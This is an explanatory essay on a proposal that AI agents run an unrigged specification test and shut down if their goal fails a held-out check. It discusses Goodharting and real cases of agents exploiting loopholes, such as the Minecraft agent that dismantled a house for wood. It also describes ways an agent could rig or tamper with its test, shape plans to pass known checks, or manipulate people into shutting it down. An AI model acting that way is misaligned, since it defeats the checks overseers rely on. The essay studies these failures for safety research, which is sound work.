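# What passing a single unrigged specification test can show about an agent's goals

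## An agent that shuts down if its goal fails a check

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions to bring about some outcome. Its designers have to state that outcome in words or code, and this statement is the agent's goal specification, g. A short request usually works between people because the listener fills in the rest from the situation and shared habits. Software may not fill in those gaps. *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026), an essay on the website of the security writer Bruce Schneier, describes a hypothetical agent that responds to a request for coffee by buying a coffee plantation or ordering a cup for delivery in three weeks. Both actions count as getting coffee, but neither is what the person asking would want.

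Jeremy Gillen (2025) proposed in *Detect Goodhart and shut down*, a post of 22 January on the forum LessWrong, that an agent should look for this kind of gap itself. The agent's goal would have the form "pursue g if g is correctly specified, otherwise shut down", and one test would settle whether g is correctly specified. In this specification test, the agent works out a plan that aims only at g, then checks whether the plan also meets further requirements that the designers kept back from the planner. The test has to be unrigged, which means that neither the agent nor the designers have steered its result. The agent carries on if the plan passes and shuts down if it fails. Gillen, an independent researcher in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) and formerly on a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the idea expecting it to have fatal flaws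 and hoping for feedback. Everything the agent does next can depend on a single pass, so it matters what a single pass is evidence of.

### Goodharting and overfitting

The plantation satisfies the wording of the request but defeats its purpose. Alignment researchers call this Goodharting, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines the idea more precisely. A regulator has a true goal, which gives every state of the world s a value G(s). The regulator doesn't fully know G, so it acts on a proxy M(s), for example by permitting only states where M(s) is at least some threshold c. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimising M destroys the statistical relationship with G that made M worth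 using.

Their paper separates four ways for this to happen. In regressional Goodhart, M equals G plus random noise, so choosing states with a high M also selects for high noise, and G is predictably lower than M. Every imperfect proxy has this fault. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches states unlike those where people observed the relationship between M and G. For example, a wind gauge that reads too low above its design limit is a fair guide to wind damage in ordinary weather but not in a storm. In causal Goodhart, the intervention itself breaks the link, as when somebody uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills and builds so many that they change the wind. Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. The usual example, which may not be true, is a British bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras.

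Gillen is mostly concerned with the extremal and causal kinds. A planner that compares the predicted consequences of a wide range of plans will consider some very odd ones, and if g has a loophole, an odd plan may exploit it. By April 2020, DeepMind (2020) had collected around 60 real examples of artificial agents exploiting a loophole in their task.

When the post appeared, people disagreed about whether language models do this. The forum's record of Gillen's comments, *All of Jeremy Gillen's Comments + Replies*, includes an exchange on the question with a reader named Garrett Baker. Gillen thought that the language models of early 2025 did not really have the problem, plausibly because they lean towards normal behaviour. Baker answered with cases from the game Minecraft. Claude Sonnet, told to collect wood, had dismantled someone's house to get it. Claude, asked to protect a player, had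 also repeatedly teleported to them and built walls around them whenever monsters were near, which kept the player safe but unable to move. Gillen suspected that the agent in the first case had simply not perceived enough of its surroundings. Baker replied that an agent can have two faults at once, and that adding the words "without breaking my house" would have prevented this one. Both explanations fit what happened, so a bad result does not by itself show whether the fault lay in the goal or in the agent's view of the world.

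The remedy in the post comes from an analogy with machine learning. A model overfits when it learns a strange rule that reproduces its training data but fails on anything new. Engineers detect this with a validation set, which is data they hold out of training and use only for checking. They can hold some out because they have more data than they need to pin down the right model. Each data point adds its own small term to the loss, the total error that training minimises, so training still works without some of them. A good score on data that the model wasn't optimised for is strong evidence against overfitting. Gillen compares the plan to the model and the goal specification to the training data. A plan that uses a loophole is a strange solution that happens to fit the stated requirements, and requirements hidden from the planner might expose it.

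Machine learning also uses regularisation, which makes overfitting less likely by penalising strange solutions. The post lists two counterparts for agents: quantilizers, which pick at random from among the better ordinary plans instead of searching for the best one, and penalties on an agent's side effects. Validation is meant only to detect a loophole after the planner has found it.

### Splitting a goal in two

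A data set can be split because it has thousands of separate entries, but half of a goal such as "a hot cup of coffee should be in front of me in 5 minutes" is no longer a goal. The designers therefore have to start with a redundant specification. They describe the outcome they want, the properties they expect of plans that lead to it, and the later consequences they expect, each at several levels of detail, until the descriptions overlap. They then split these descriptions into a target goal, g, which they give to the planner, and a validation goal, q.

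Gillen's more elaborate example is a machine that must copy a strawberry down to its cells, but not its molecules. The planner receives six descriptions: how the copy looks to a camera from various angles, the approximate chemical make-up of every 0.01 cubic millimetre, the absence of any difference to the world outside the room, the effort the plan may take, how normal the plan should be, and the results of laboratory comparisons between the two strawberries. The designers hold back three more for the check: the number, types and positions of the cells, a ban on building tiny self-copying machines at any point in the plan, and a lack of effect on outside quantities such as world population, energy use, and the biomass within 100 kilometres after 50 days and after 5,000. The check relies on overlap between the two sets. A copy with the right look and chemistry ought to have the right cells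 too, and if it does not, the planner has found a kind of strawberry that the designers never had in mind. The example assumes that someone can translate these descriptions into the terms of the agent's own model of the world. Gillen says that nobody quite knows how to do this, and sets the problem aside.

In the coffee example, g is a single line: in 5 minutes, the user has hot coffee on the desk. The validation goal q has nine items.

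- The building's use of energy, water and gas stays within normal bounds.
- Nothing in the house makes a loud noise during those 5 minutes.
- The house ends up with neither more nor fewer people in it.
- The plan does not change how many people will probably visit the building over the next week.
- Electromagnetic radiation stays roughly within its usual bounds.
- Everyone in the vicinity spends roughly as much money as before.
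- No information that anyone could act on leaves the building.
- The water boils in the kitchen kettle.
- The coffee comes from the grounds in the cupboard.

The nine items in q rule out some plans that achieve g but allow others. The three-week delivery is never checked against them, because it breaks the time limit in g. Ordering from every café within reach, to be nearly certain that at least one courier arrives in time, achieves g. But it fails several items in q, because it spends money, sends orders out of the building, brings a crowd to the door, and leaves the kettle and cupboard untouched. A plan to boil the kettle and carry a cup to the desk passes. Since neither g nor q mentions a cup, a plan to boil the kettle, brew the coffee from the cupboard, and pour it straight onto the desk also passes. It gives the user hot coffee on the desk, uses the usual amount of water and electricity,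 and brings no noise or visitors.

The puddle also shows a limit of the analogy. Engineers normally draw a validation set from the same source as the training data, often at random, so the set has a decent chance of revealing a flaw that matters on new data. But the coffee agent's designers write q by hand, and it covers the troubles they thought of. Gillen calls the method a warning flag that is not foolproof, and says both halves need very careful crafting. Designers can also undermine the check by reworking g after each failure until some version passes, because they are then in effect training on the validation set.

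### Clever solutions and loopholes

A reader of the post questioned the whole idea. People will want advanced AI to find clever solutions that nobody expected, but the reader argued that these don't differ in structure from Goodharting, and that which label we use depends on whether we like the outcome. A system that reliably blocks bad surprises will therefore block good ones too. The reader called this loss of usefulness in return for safety an alignment tax, and thought it might be worth accepting.

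Gillen replied that there is a principled line, and a plan crosses it if it exploits a difference between the goal specification and the designers' actual goal. Information about the actual goal can reveal when a plan does this. The test avoids the tax if q contains only things the designers actually want, but extra constraints would bring the tax back.

The reader then distinguished three cases. If designers add a requirement only because they expect solutions to meet it, they rule out solutions they haven't imagined. If they add requirements that seem redundant with each other, they lose nothing, and the design is conservative. It is better still to give the planner only some of those redundant requirements and have a breach of the others trigger a shutdown, provided that a shutdown makes the organisation find out who got the specification wrong. The reader compared this to Richard Feynman's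 1986 account of the space shuttle software, in which an independent group tested the finished code as an adversary would, and everyone treated an error at that stage as very serious. Gillen agreed, and conceded that the post had perhaps put too much emphasis on writing down mere expectations. But some expectations are also desires. People both expect and want coffee-making to be quiet, for example, so a very noisy first plan is a sign that the specification is badly wrong.

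By that standard the coffee example is a mixture. Most people do object to strangers at the door and unplanned spending. Few care whether the water boils in a kettle or a microwave, yet a plan that uses the microwave fails q, which would be a false alarm because nothing is wrong with the specification. Designers can follow Gillen's rule and remove the kettle from q, but the kettle and cupboard items are also the ones that constrain the plan most, and without them q would catch fewer odd plans. The reply does answer the objection as the reader put it, since the line between cleverness and loophole exists whenever the designers have a definite goal, but the test enforces only as much of that line as they managed to write into q.

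### The scheme step by step

So far the check is outside the agent, and Gillen regards this as the check's main flaw. A planner that knows its plan must pass a validation step will look for a way around it. The second half of the post therefore moves the check into the goal. It uses a fact-conditional goal, where what the agent pursues depends on whether some fact holds. In Gillen's example, an agent wants diamonds if every swan is white, and knowledge if any swan is not. Such a goal is strange, but an agent can have it for its own sake. It also fits within standard utility theory, where a rational agent ranks its options by expected utility, as long as the fact counts as part of the outcome. The agent then values the same diamonds highly if all swans are white and not at all if any swan is black.

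The semi-formal version has these parts.

1. A world model, WM, takes a plan p and a goal and returns "true" if the plan achieves the goal, and "false" otherwise.
2. An optimiser, O, takes the world model and a goal and returns a plan that achieves the goal. O(WM, g) is thus a plan for g alone.
3. The designers insert into WM a variable h, which stands for "g is correctly specified". Only one kind of evidence bears on h. If O(WM, g) ran right now and produced a plan p, would WM(p, q) be true? A yes is evidence for h, and a no is evidence against it.
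4. The agent's actual goal is the wrapper u = "g if h, else shutdown".
5. The agent runs O(WM, u) and begins to carry out the resulting plan. Which half of u applies depends on h, so finding out about h is valuable, and the plan includes a step that computes WM(O(WM, g), q).
6. If the answer is true, the agent executes the rest of the plan, which pursues g. If it is false, the agent pursues shutdown.

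The expression in step 5 is the specification test, which is evaluated from the inside out. O(WM, g) produces a coffee plan without regard for q, perhaps the one with the many couriers. WM then predicts whether that plan would keep the spending, the noise and the rest within the limits of q. Here WM predicts that it would not, so the agent shuts down before placing any orders.

The optimiser runs once for u and, inside the test, once for g. The run inside the test must not contain any hint that a test is under way, or it would produce a plan designed to pass. Gillen says the scheme depends on the assumption that such hints can be kept out. An outside engineer could run the same computation before switching the agent on, but Gillen has the agent run it in the hope of extending the scheme to cases where a breach of q only becomes apparent partway through the plan.

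### What a pass bears on

Suppose the test comes out true. Someone might take that as support for any of three claims:

- (a) this plan is acceptable;
- (b) g matches what the designers want;
- (c) the agent really pursues u.

Let T be the set of plans that achieve g, V the set of plans that meet q, and A the set of plans that the designers would accept if they fully understood them. If the world model predicts correctly, a pass shows that the plan p is in both T and V.

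Claim (a) is that p lies in A. The test bears on this directly, because it examines p itself and each item in q rules out one way for p to be unacceptable. The remaining doubt comes from what q omits, such as the cup, and from WM, since the verdict is a prediction made before the plan is carried out. A smaller gap is that the test examines O(WM, g), while the agent goes on to execute the remainder of O(WM, u), and Gillen's outline doesn't require the two to match. A goal such as hot coffee on the desk can usually be achieved by many plans. If the optimiser can return different ones on different runs, the agent might test the kettle plan and carry out another. Designers could close this gap by having the agent execute exactly the plan it tested.

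Claim (b) is that all the plans in T, or at least those the optimiser is likely to reach, lie in A. One passing plan cannot establish this, and the support it gives is indirect. When O searched for a way to achieve g, it had no reason to favour plans that also satisfy q. If g had many attractive loopholes, the plan would probably have failed some part of q, so its passing is some evidence that g is sound. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely q is to catch a loophole, which the scheme does not specify. It also depends on the optimiser because, as Manheim and Garrabrant point out, Goodhart effects matter more when more power goes into optimising the proxy. A weaker planner might return the kettle plan for the same g that leads a stronger one to summon every courier in town. Even with the same planner, g may call for a quite different plan when the cupboard is empty, and the earlier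 test did not check that plan.

A failure would be more informative about claim (b) than a pass is. If q contains only things the designers want, then every acceptable plan meets q, and A lies inside V. A plan that achieves g but fails q is then unacceptable, so finding one proves that g admits an unacceptable plan. Given Gillen's condition on q and an accurate world model, a single failure can therefore refute the specification, but a single pass cannot prove it. The label on h tends to hide this, because "g is correctly specified" is a statement about g in general, while h depends only on the result for one plan.

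The test has no bearing on claim (c). The expression WM(O(WM, g), q) contains a world model, an optimiser, a goal and a validation goal, but not u or anything else about what the agent is really trying to do, so its value would be the same whatever the agent was pursuing. The scheme assumes from the start that the agent pursues u, and the agent cares about the answer because of that assumption.

A commenter who posts as EJT came close to this point while discussing with Gillen why the agent would not tamper with the test. Gillen had compared the agent to a patient, who does not falsify a medical test, since the patient needs the true result to decide what to do next. EJT replied that the truth is useful to the patient because of the patient's goals. EJT thought the validation result would be useful to an agent only if the agent's goal was to do what humans really want, and that we should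 not assume this because alignment is difficult. Gillen answered that u makes information about h useful even when g is a poor specification. Gillen's answer is right about an agent that has u, so EJT's condition is stronger than it needs to be, but the answer does not show that a particular agent has u.

For that, Gillen relies on people understanding the AI's algorithm rather than on the test. They must understand it well enough to say what its components are, how it stores its goals and whether those goals ever change. Gillen calls this understanding a prerequisite. Without it, an agent with a different goal could run the same computation, get the same "true", and carry on as before. Gillen adds that specifying h inside the world model of an advanced AI could be very difficult.

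## What it means for the test to be unrigged

A pass is evidence about a plan only if the plan passed because it met q. Rigging the test means doing something because it makes a pass or a fail more likely. This can happen in three ways in Gillen's scheme.

- The agent tampers with the test. It might delete the item about spending from q, or overwrite a "false" with a "true".
- The planner shapes its plan to satisfy a check it knows about. If it knows that q covers spending and visitors, it can still summon a courier from every café, but postpone the bills and keep the couriers across the street.
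- The designers adjust g after every failure until some version passes, whether or not they have understood what was wrong with the earlier ones.

Gillen's defences deal with the agent and the planner. Against the designers, the post offers only a warning.

### Keeping the planner ignorant

The planner can't aim at passing a check it doesn't know about. When O runs inside the test, Gillen wants the world model to describe the situation as it was when the agent first made its plan for u, so that O expects its coffee plan to be executed directly. One reason to think this is feasible, according to *Detect Goodhart and shut down*, is that simulating other agents is common. Game-playing programs routinely predict their opponents' moves, and the simulated opponent never discovers that it is simulated.

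The comparison with chess is weaker than it looks, because a simulated chess opponent needs to know only about the board, while the coffee planner needs a model of the building, the people in it, and perhaps the computer it runs on. Any of these could contain a clue that it is being tested. The designers also add a clue when they insert h into WM, because the definition of h describes the test. O would therefore need a copy of WM with that part removed. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen et al., 2025) argues that evaluations in general have to allow for systems that understand their circumstances.

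Ignorance of the checker also doesn't stop the AI from breaking it by accident. One reader of the post suggested having the AI plan inside a second model of the world, in which its output goes directly to its limbs or screen with no checker in between. The reader then noticed that if the plan involved editing the AI's own source code at a certain place, the same keystrokes could break the checker in the real program, because part of it might sit at that place. Gillen could not see how this suggestion differed from the scheme in the post, where the same accident could happen, but only after the first check was over.

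### Making h a fact that no action can change

The agent itself does know about the test, so the test needs a different defence against it. Gillen worries that the agent will "manage the news", as a government might by suppressing a bad report. An agent that treats "g is correctly specified" as something it can influence will push it in whichever direction it values more. Gillen therefore wants the agent to treat h as a logical fact, or as a fact about a past it cannot affect. For example, whether 7,919 is prime is a logical fact, so someone who would like it to be prime gains nothing by altering a printed table of primes.

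Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) made this idea precise in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. They studied agents that act while still learning what to pursue. A reward function R assigns a number to every complete history of actions and observations. Once the history is complete, a learning process assigns a probability to each candidate R. The agent begins with a prior, which assigns a probability to each environment μ it might be in.

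A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if there is some fixed rule P(R | μ), giving the probability of each reward function in each environment, such that for every complete history

P(R | history) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | history),

where the sum runs over all the environments. The agent's actions can change what it finds out about its environment, but they can't change which reward function is right in that environment.

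A learning process is *unriggable* if, from any point in a history, the expected reward function is the same whatever policy the agent follows from then on. The expected reward function is the average of the candidate reward functions, each weighted by the probability that the agent ends up with it.

In their running example, a child will ask either its mother or its father which career to pursue, and will adopt the first answer it gets. The child's reward is 10 if the answer is "banker" but only 1 if it is "doctor", because that career is harder. Whether the child can rig the process depends on what the parents would say.

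| What the child believes about the parents | Expected reward from asking mother | Expected reward from asking father | Type of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father will say doctor | 10 | 1 | Riggable |
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each answers independently, and either answer is equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |

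When the child knows that its parents disagree, it chooses its career by choosing whom to ask, so it learns nothing from the answer. It would still ask its mother if doing so lowered the reward by 1 under both reward functions, since 9 is more than 1, even though asking her would then be the worse action for both a banker and a doctor. When the parents agree, asking either of them reveals a fact that was already settled.

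With independent parents, the process is unriggable, because the child can't improve its prospects by choosing whom to ask, but it is still influenceable. Suppose that in environment μ the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". If the child asks its mother, it becomes certain of banking, so the rule P(R | μ) must give banking probability 1. If it asks its father, it becomes certain of medicine, so the same rule must give medicine probability 1, and no rule can do both.

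Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also proved a partial converse. For any unriggable process, they can construct a large enough set of environments, and an uninfluenceable process on it, with the same probabilities for every observation and the same expected reward function after every history. The best behaviour is therefore the same under both processes. However, the constructed reward functions can be strange. For independent parents, one construction uses 1.5 times the banker function minus half the doctor function when both would say "banker", and an even mix of the two functions when they would disagree. These average out to the plain banker function, which the child adopts on hearing "banker" from its mother, but the even mix doesn't correspond to any fact about the right career that anyone had in mind.

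An agent can still manipulate a process that is unriggable in this sense. In another of their examples, a coin decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent may swap the two reward functions. Each still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Similarly, if a specification test had an even chance of a pass, an agent could swap the labels "pass" and "fail" beforehand. The chance of a pass would stay at one half, but sound specifications would fail and faulty ones would pass. Gillen's scheme therefore needs h to be uninfluenceable.

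Armstrong and colleagues give a general way to prevent rigging, which they explain with an envelope. If an agent has to maximise whatever reward someone will write in the envelope in an hour, it can write its own. It gains nothing by doing so if it instead has to maximise the reward someone would have written had nobody switched the agent on. Gillen's h has the same counterfactual form, since it depends on what O(WM, g) would produce if it ran.

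The answer depends on what O would produce if it ran "right now", and the agent can change what is true right now. If the agent pours the coffee grounds down the sink before running the test, O may return a plan with couriers, which fails q. The agent has then steered the result without anyone touching the test. To rule this out, the designers would have to tie h to a copy of WM, g and q from before the agent's first action, so that nothing the agent did could change the answer. The drawback is that they could not correct q later. If they keep that option, the agent can try to influence their corrections, and Armstrong and colleagues point out that a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable.

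### What the agent gains from an honest answer

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that g is worth 10 to the coffee agent if h is true, shutdown is worth 1 if h is false, and everything else is worth 0. Suppose also that the agent starts out thinking h is 50% likely to be true.

If the agent takes h to be whatever the test reports, an honest test is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 and a faked pass is worth 10, so it will fake the pass. If h is a fact that the test only reveals, an honest test is still worth 5.5. But after faking a pass the agent knows no more than before, and pursuing g is then worth only 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the agent does better with an honest test.

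The margin is only 0.5, however, so an agent would skip the test and pursue g if running the test reduced its utility by more than that. In general, let p be the agent's initial probability for h, G the value of g if h is true, and S the value of shutdown if h is false. The test is worth the smaller of pG and (1 − p)S to the agent. An agent that is nearly certain of its specification, or cares little about shutting down, therefore has almost no reason to run the test.

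Armstrong and colleagues observed a related failure in a small simulation. Their agent moved around a grid of twelve squares with money to the north, worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope to the south, worth 1 to a doctor. Each step reduced its reward by 0.1. The agent could ask either parent which career to pursue, and it knew that both would say "doctor". But its reward function stayed an even mix of the two careers until it asked, so it rigged the learning process by never asking and went straight for the money. It scored 4.9 under the mixed reward function. Under the reward function its parents would have given it, it scored −0.1, while an agent using the counterfactual method scored 0.9.

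### Whether the agent needs incomplete preferences

EJT, the commenter who doubted that the agent would want the true result, had first objected that if the agent believes it can't influence whether its plan passes, that belief conflicts with everything else it knows about the world. Either its beliefs are inconsistent, or it will correct this one, or it will come to believe something false about how the world works. Gillen replied that this was a misreading. The agent's beliefs are all true, and it knows it could manipulate the test but doesn't want to, which was the point of comparing it to a patient taking a medical test.

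EJT then suspected that an agent with this goal would have to rank outcomes incompletely. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are incomplete if some pairs have no ranking, so that slightly improving one option doesn't make the agent prefer it. EJT argued that a useful agent must prefer some plans to others, say A+ to A. If its preferences are complete and transitive, it can't be indifferent between shutdown and each plan. If it is indifferent between shutdown and A, it prefers A+ to shutdown and may try to make A+ pass. If it is indifferent between shutdown and A+, it prefers shutdown to A and may try to make A fail. EJT's remedy was to train the agent to have no preference between any two outcomes that differ in whether the plan passes.

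EJT described this as "basically my Second Theorem", which comes from a paper on agents with an off button. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) first proves that, under six conditions, an agent that prefers its button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the pressing, and an agent that prefers it pressed will try to cause it. The Second Theorem suggests that useful agents with complete preferences will usually have one preference or the other. For example, such an agent might discover anything from 0 to 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, which makes 36 pairs of a short run and a long run. If the agent always prefers more facts within runs of the same length, it can lack a preference in at most 6 of the pairs.

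Gillen answered that EJT had left out h, and that the outcomes have to record whether h is true as well as whether the agent pursued g or shut down. Without h, the ranking loses information, because the agent may well prefer that h be true, as a patient prefers to be healthy.

A ranking of outcomes that takes h into account can be complete, meaning that it ranks every pair of outcomes. For example, A+ could be worth 10 and A worth 8 if h is true, shutdown worth 1 if h is false, and everything else worth 0. The agent then prefers A+ with a true h to shutdown with a false h, but it can't get from the second to the first by faking a pass. When h is false, a faked pass gives it A+ with a false h, worth 0, instead of shutdown, worth 1. Thornley's first result doesn't cover this case because it assumes that manipulating the button changes only the chance of a press, and not what the agent can expect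 once the button is or isn't pressed. Here a faked pass does change what the agent can expect, because h is true after an honest pass but may be false after a faked one.

Gillen is therefore right that the scheme doesn't need incomplete preferences, provided that the agent has u and the designers have defined h correctly. EJT's doubt about the medical analogy is relevant to these conditions, because patients do sometimes cheat on medical tests. A pilot who will lose a licence over poor eyesight has a reason to memorise the chart, because what the pilot wants depends on the certificate, not on the eyes. An agent has the same kind of reason to cheat if its h has changed from "g is correctly specified" to "the test reported a pass".

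A point about conditional preferences in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) helps Gillen's side. Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk than leave it, but once told to drop it, the dog prefers to do so. An agent could likewise prefer to keep running in general and prefer to stop once someone has asked. Thorstad's agent does this because it cares about human preferences, whereas Gillen's needs only u, but in both cases the designers have to give the agent the right motive.

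Incomplete preferences also have drawbacks. Thorstad discusses work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents in small grid worlds to have no preference between runs of different lengths. The training worked almost perfectly by their measures. But in a world where pressing a button adds three steps to a two-step run, such an agent chooses at random between the short run and the long one, however many more coins the long one offers. Gillen similarly criticized methods that try to remove any preference between shutting down and carrying on, calling them unnatural.

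### Placing a higher value on shutdown

The post adds an "escape valve" in case the definition of h turns out to be open to manipulation. The designers make shutdown worth more to the agent than g. If the agent then rigs the test, it will do so to fail the test and shut down.

This gives the agent a motive to fail the test only if the first defence has already broken. Suppose shutdown is now worth 20, with the other numbers as before. An honest test is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15. If the agent takes h to be whatever the test reports, a faked fail is worth 20, so it will cheat. If h is a fact the agent cannot change, faking a fail and shutting down is worth 0.5 × 20 = 10, so the honest test is still better. The higher shutdown value also gives the agent more reason to run the test, because the gain over acting without it rises from 0.5 to 5.

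An agent with a manipulable h and a strong wish to shut down may do worse than fake a result. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) argues against designs that value shutdown because such an agent would manipulate people into switching it off. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose agents whose only final goal is to be shut down. They accept that such manipulation could make the agents unsafe or useless. For example, an agent meant to draw cute animals might draw disturbing ones until somebody shut it down. They still think this is a good way to fail, because the agent ends up switched off and its makers can adjust the design and try again.

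Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, is more cautious about a similar proposal. An AI might shut itself down by drastic means, even by blowing up the world. It might first launch other AI systems to make sure it stays off, or delay while it arranges favourable conditions. Gillen's agent can shut itself down more easily than most, because it only has to fail a test that it runs itself. But Conitzer also worries that people might respond to each shutdown by making the next one harder, which would make the safeguard pointless. In Gillen's scheme, that would mean loosening q or reworking g after every fail. Both sides would then be rigging the test, the designers towards a pass and the agent towards a fail.

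If the agent values shutdown more than g, it has no motive to fake a pass, so a pass is unlikely to be faked. A fail is less informative, because it could mean either that g has a loophole or that the agent wanted to be shut down. The escape valve therefore leads to fewer false passes but more false alarms, which is a good trade if the agent is easy to restart.

### An honest test that catches nothing

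Suppose all these defences work. The agent wants the true answer, the planner has no information that a check exists, and the designers wrote g and q once and never changed them. Suppose also that q is a single line about whether there will be coffee on the desk in 5 minutes.

Every plan meets this requirement, so every specification passes. The test also meets the formal definition of uninfluenceable, since the rule that gives "pursue g" a probability of 1 in every environment satisfies the equation. The test cannot be rigged, but its detection power, the probability that it fails a faulty specification, is zero. If 50 out of 100 candidate specifications have a dangerous loophole, all 100 pass, including those 50.

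Nobody would write that line on purpose, but it is easy to write one that has the same effect. Someone might reasonably write "The coffee on the desk is hot", but g already requires hot coffee, so any plan that achieves g will meet it, including the plan with a courier from every café. A limit on changes to world population is a sensible check on a machine that copies strawberries cell by cell, but hardly any plan for making coffee would break it. Preventing rigging rules out the possibility that somebody arranged the pass. However, q might have let a faulty g through anyway, and how likely that is depends on which loopholes g has and which of them q covers.

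## How far one pass should change our beliefs

To weigh a pass, designers need to know how often a faulty g would pass and how often a sound one would. Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, combines these two numbers with what the designers believed beforehand:

odds that g is right after a pass = odds before × P(pass | g is right) / P(pass | g is wrong)

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 30% means odds of 3 to 7. P(pass | g is right) is the probability of a pass if the goal g is right. The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a pass is if g is right than if g is wrong. As in claim (b), g is right if the designers would accept the plans that the optimiser is likely to reach from g.

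Suppose that before the test the designers are 30% confident that g is right, and that a right g passes 95% of the time. Their confidence after a pass then depends on how often a wrong g passes.

| How often a wrong g passes | Likelihood ratio | Odds after a pass | Probability that g is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 3 to 7 | 30% |
| 40% | 2.4 | about 1 to 1 | about 50% |
| 1% | 95 | about 41 to 1 | about 98% |

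Counting cases gives the same answers. Out of 1,000 specifications, 300 are right, and 285 of those pass. If 40% of the 700 wrong ones also pass, that adds 280, so a specification that passes is about as likely to be wrong as right. If only 1% of the wrong ones pass, that adds 7, so about 98% of the specifications that pass are right.

In the first row, sound specifications almost always pass, but faulty ones pass just as often, so a pass is no evidence that a specification is sound. The designers can reach 98% confidence only if they have good reason to think that a wrong g passes 1 time in 100 rather than 40.

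### Detection power depends on the fault

The test's detection power is 5%, 60% and 99% in the three rows above. But a specification can be faulty in many ways, and a requirement that exposes one fault may be irrelevant to another. For example, the ban on loud noises in the house and the limit on spending, two of the coffee agent's nine requirements, may expose different faults.

| Plan that exploits a loophole in g | Does the noise limit catch it? | Does the spending limit catch it? |
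|---|---|---|
| Order from every café within reach | Only if the couriers make enough noise | Yes |
| Break down a locked kitchen door to reach the kettle in time | Yes | No, if the repair bill comes later |
| Take a housemate's fresh cup | No | No |
| Pour the coffee straight onto the desk | No | No |

The other seven requirements may not rule out the theft either. If the housemate brewed the coffee with the kitchen kettle and the grounds in the cupboard, the plan could satisfy all nine.

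Suppose the test consists of these two limits, and that it always catches the café and door loopholes but never the theft or puddle loopholes. Of 1,000 specifications, 300 are right, 280 have the café loophole, 280 have the door loophole, 70 have the theft loophole and 70 have the puddle loophole. The test catches 560 of the 700 wrong ones, so its detection power is 80%. With the same 5% false alarm rate, 425 specifications pass, and 285 of them are right. A pass therefore raises the probability that g is right from 30% to 67%. But it also raises the probability of the puddle loophole from 7% to about 16%, because 70 of the 425 have it. Ruling out some faults makes every remaining possibility more probable, including the faults that the test can't catch.

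If the theft and the puddle were the common loopholes instead, with 280 specifications each, and the other two had 70 each, the same test would have an overall detection power of 20%. A pass would then raise the probability that g is right only to 34%. A single figure for detection power is therefore hard to interpret without a list of faults and some idea of how common each is.

The planner matters too, because the test can catch a loophole only if the plan uses it. Suppose g has the café loophole, but the optimiser returns the café plan half the time and an ordinary kettle plan the other half. The spending limit catches every café plan, but its detection power against this loophole is only 50%.

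### Why the planner should not build for the check

If the designers move the spending limit from q into g, the planner looks only for plans within that limit. Every plan then passes a check on spending, whether or not g has other faults, so the likelihood ratio of that check falls to 1. Moving this or any other requirement into g may well improve the plan, but it also removes a way of finding out whether g was sound.

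Philosophers of science have long argued about a similar question. *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (Dellsén 2025) says that a hypothesis accommodates data if somebody designed it to fit them, and predicts data if it fits them without having been designed to. In this sense, a hypothesis can predict data that were already known. Astronomers knew about the drift in Mercury's orbit before Einstein published general relativity, but the theory still predicted the drift if Einstein didn't use it to build the theory. Likewise, q can exist before the plan does, as long as the planner doesn't use it.

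Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, use overfitting to explain why prediction is valuable. An overfitted theory fits the measurement errors in its data, like the curve through every measured point that Douglas and Magnus (2013) describe in *State of the field*. Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists, Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator, who end up with the same data. Penny builds a theory on the first part of the data and accurately predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers on all of it. If nobody else can see the theories or how the scientists built them, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit the first part. Annie's close fit is not evidence that she avoided overfitting, because an overfitted theory would also fit closely.

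The economist John Maynard Keynes thought the special value of prediction was "altogether imaginary". A hypothesis proposed before the evidence usually has other support, and he thought this support made it stronger, not the timing. The philosopher Colin Howson gave a case where building a hypothesis to fit the data does no harm. Someone draws many tickets from an urn, putting each one back, and then proposes that the share of black tickets in the urn is close to the share among the tickets drawn. The hypothesis comes straight from the data, and the data support it well.

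Hitchcock and Sober can accept Howson's case. One of their own examples is a woman who measures her desk at 150 centimetres and concludes that it is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide, which is perfectly reasonable. Their suggestion is that accommodation is defective only when the method doesn't guard against overfitting. If the theories are open to inspection, there is a direct way to compare them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) gives the score that Hitchcock and Sober use, which is due to the statistician Hirotugu Akaike:

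score = log P(data | best-fitting version of the model) − k

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters, so each extra parameter has to improve the fit noticeably to be justified. Once both models' scores are known, it makes no further difference whether either model was fitted to the data after the fact or predicted it in advance.

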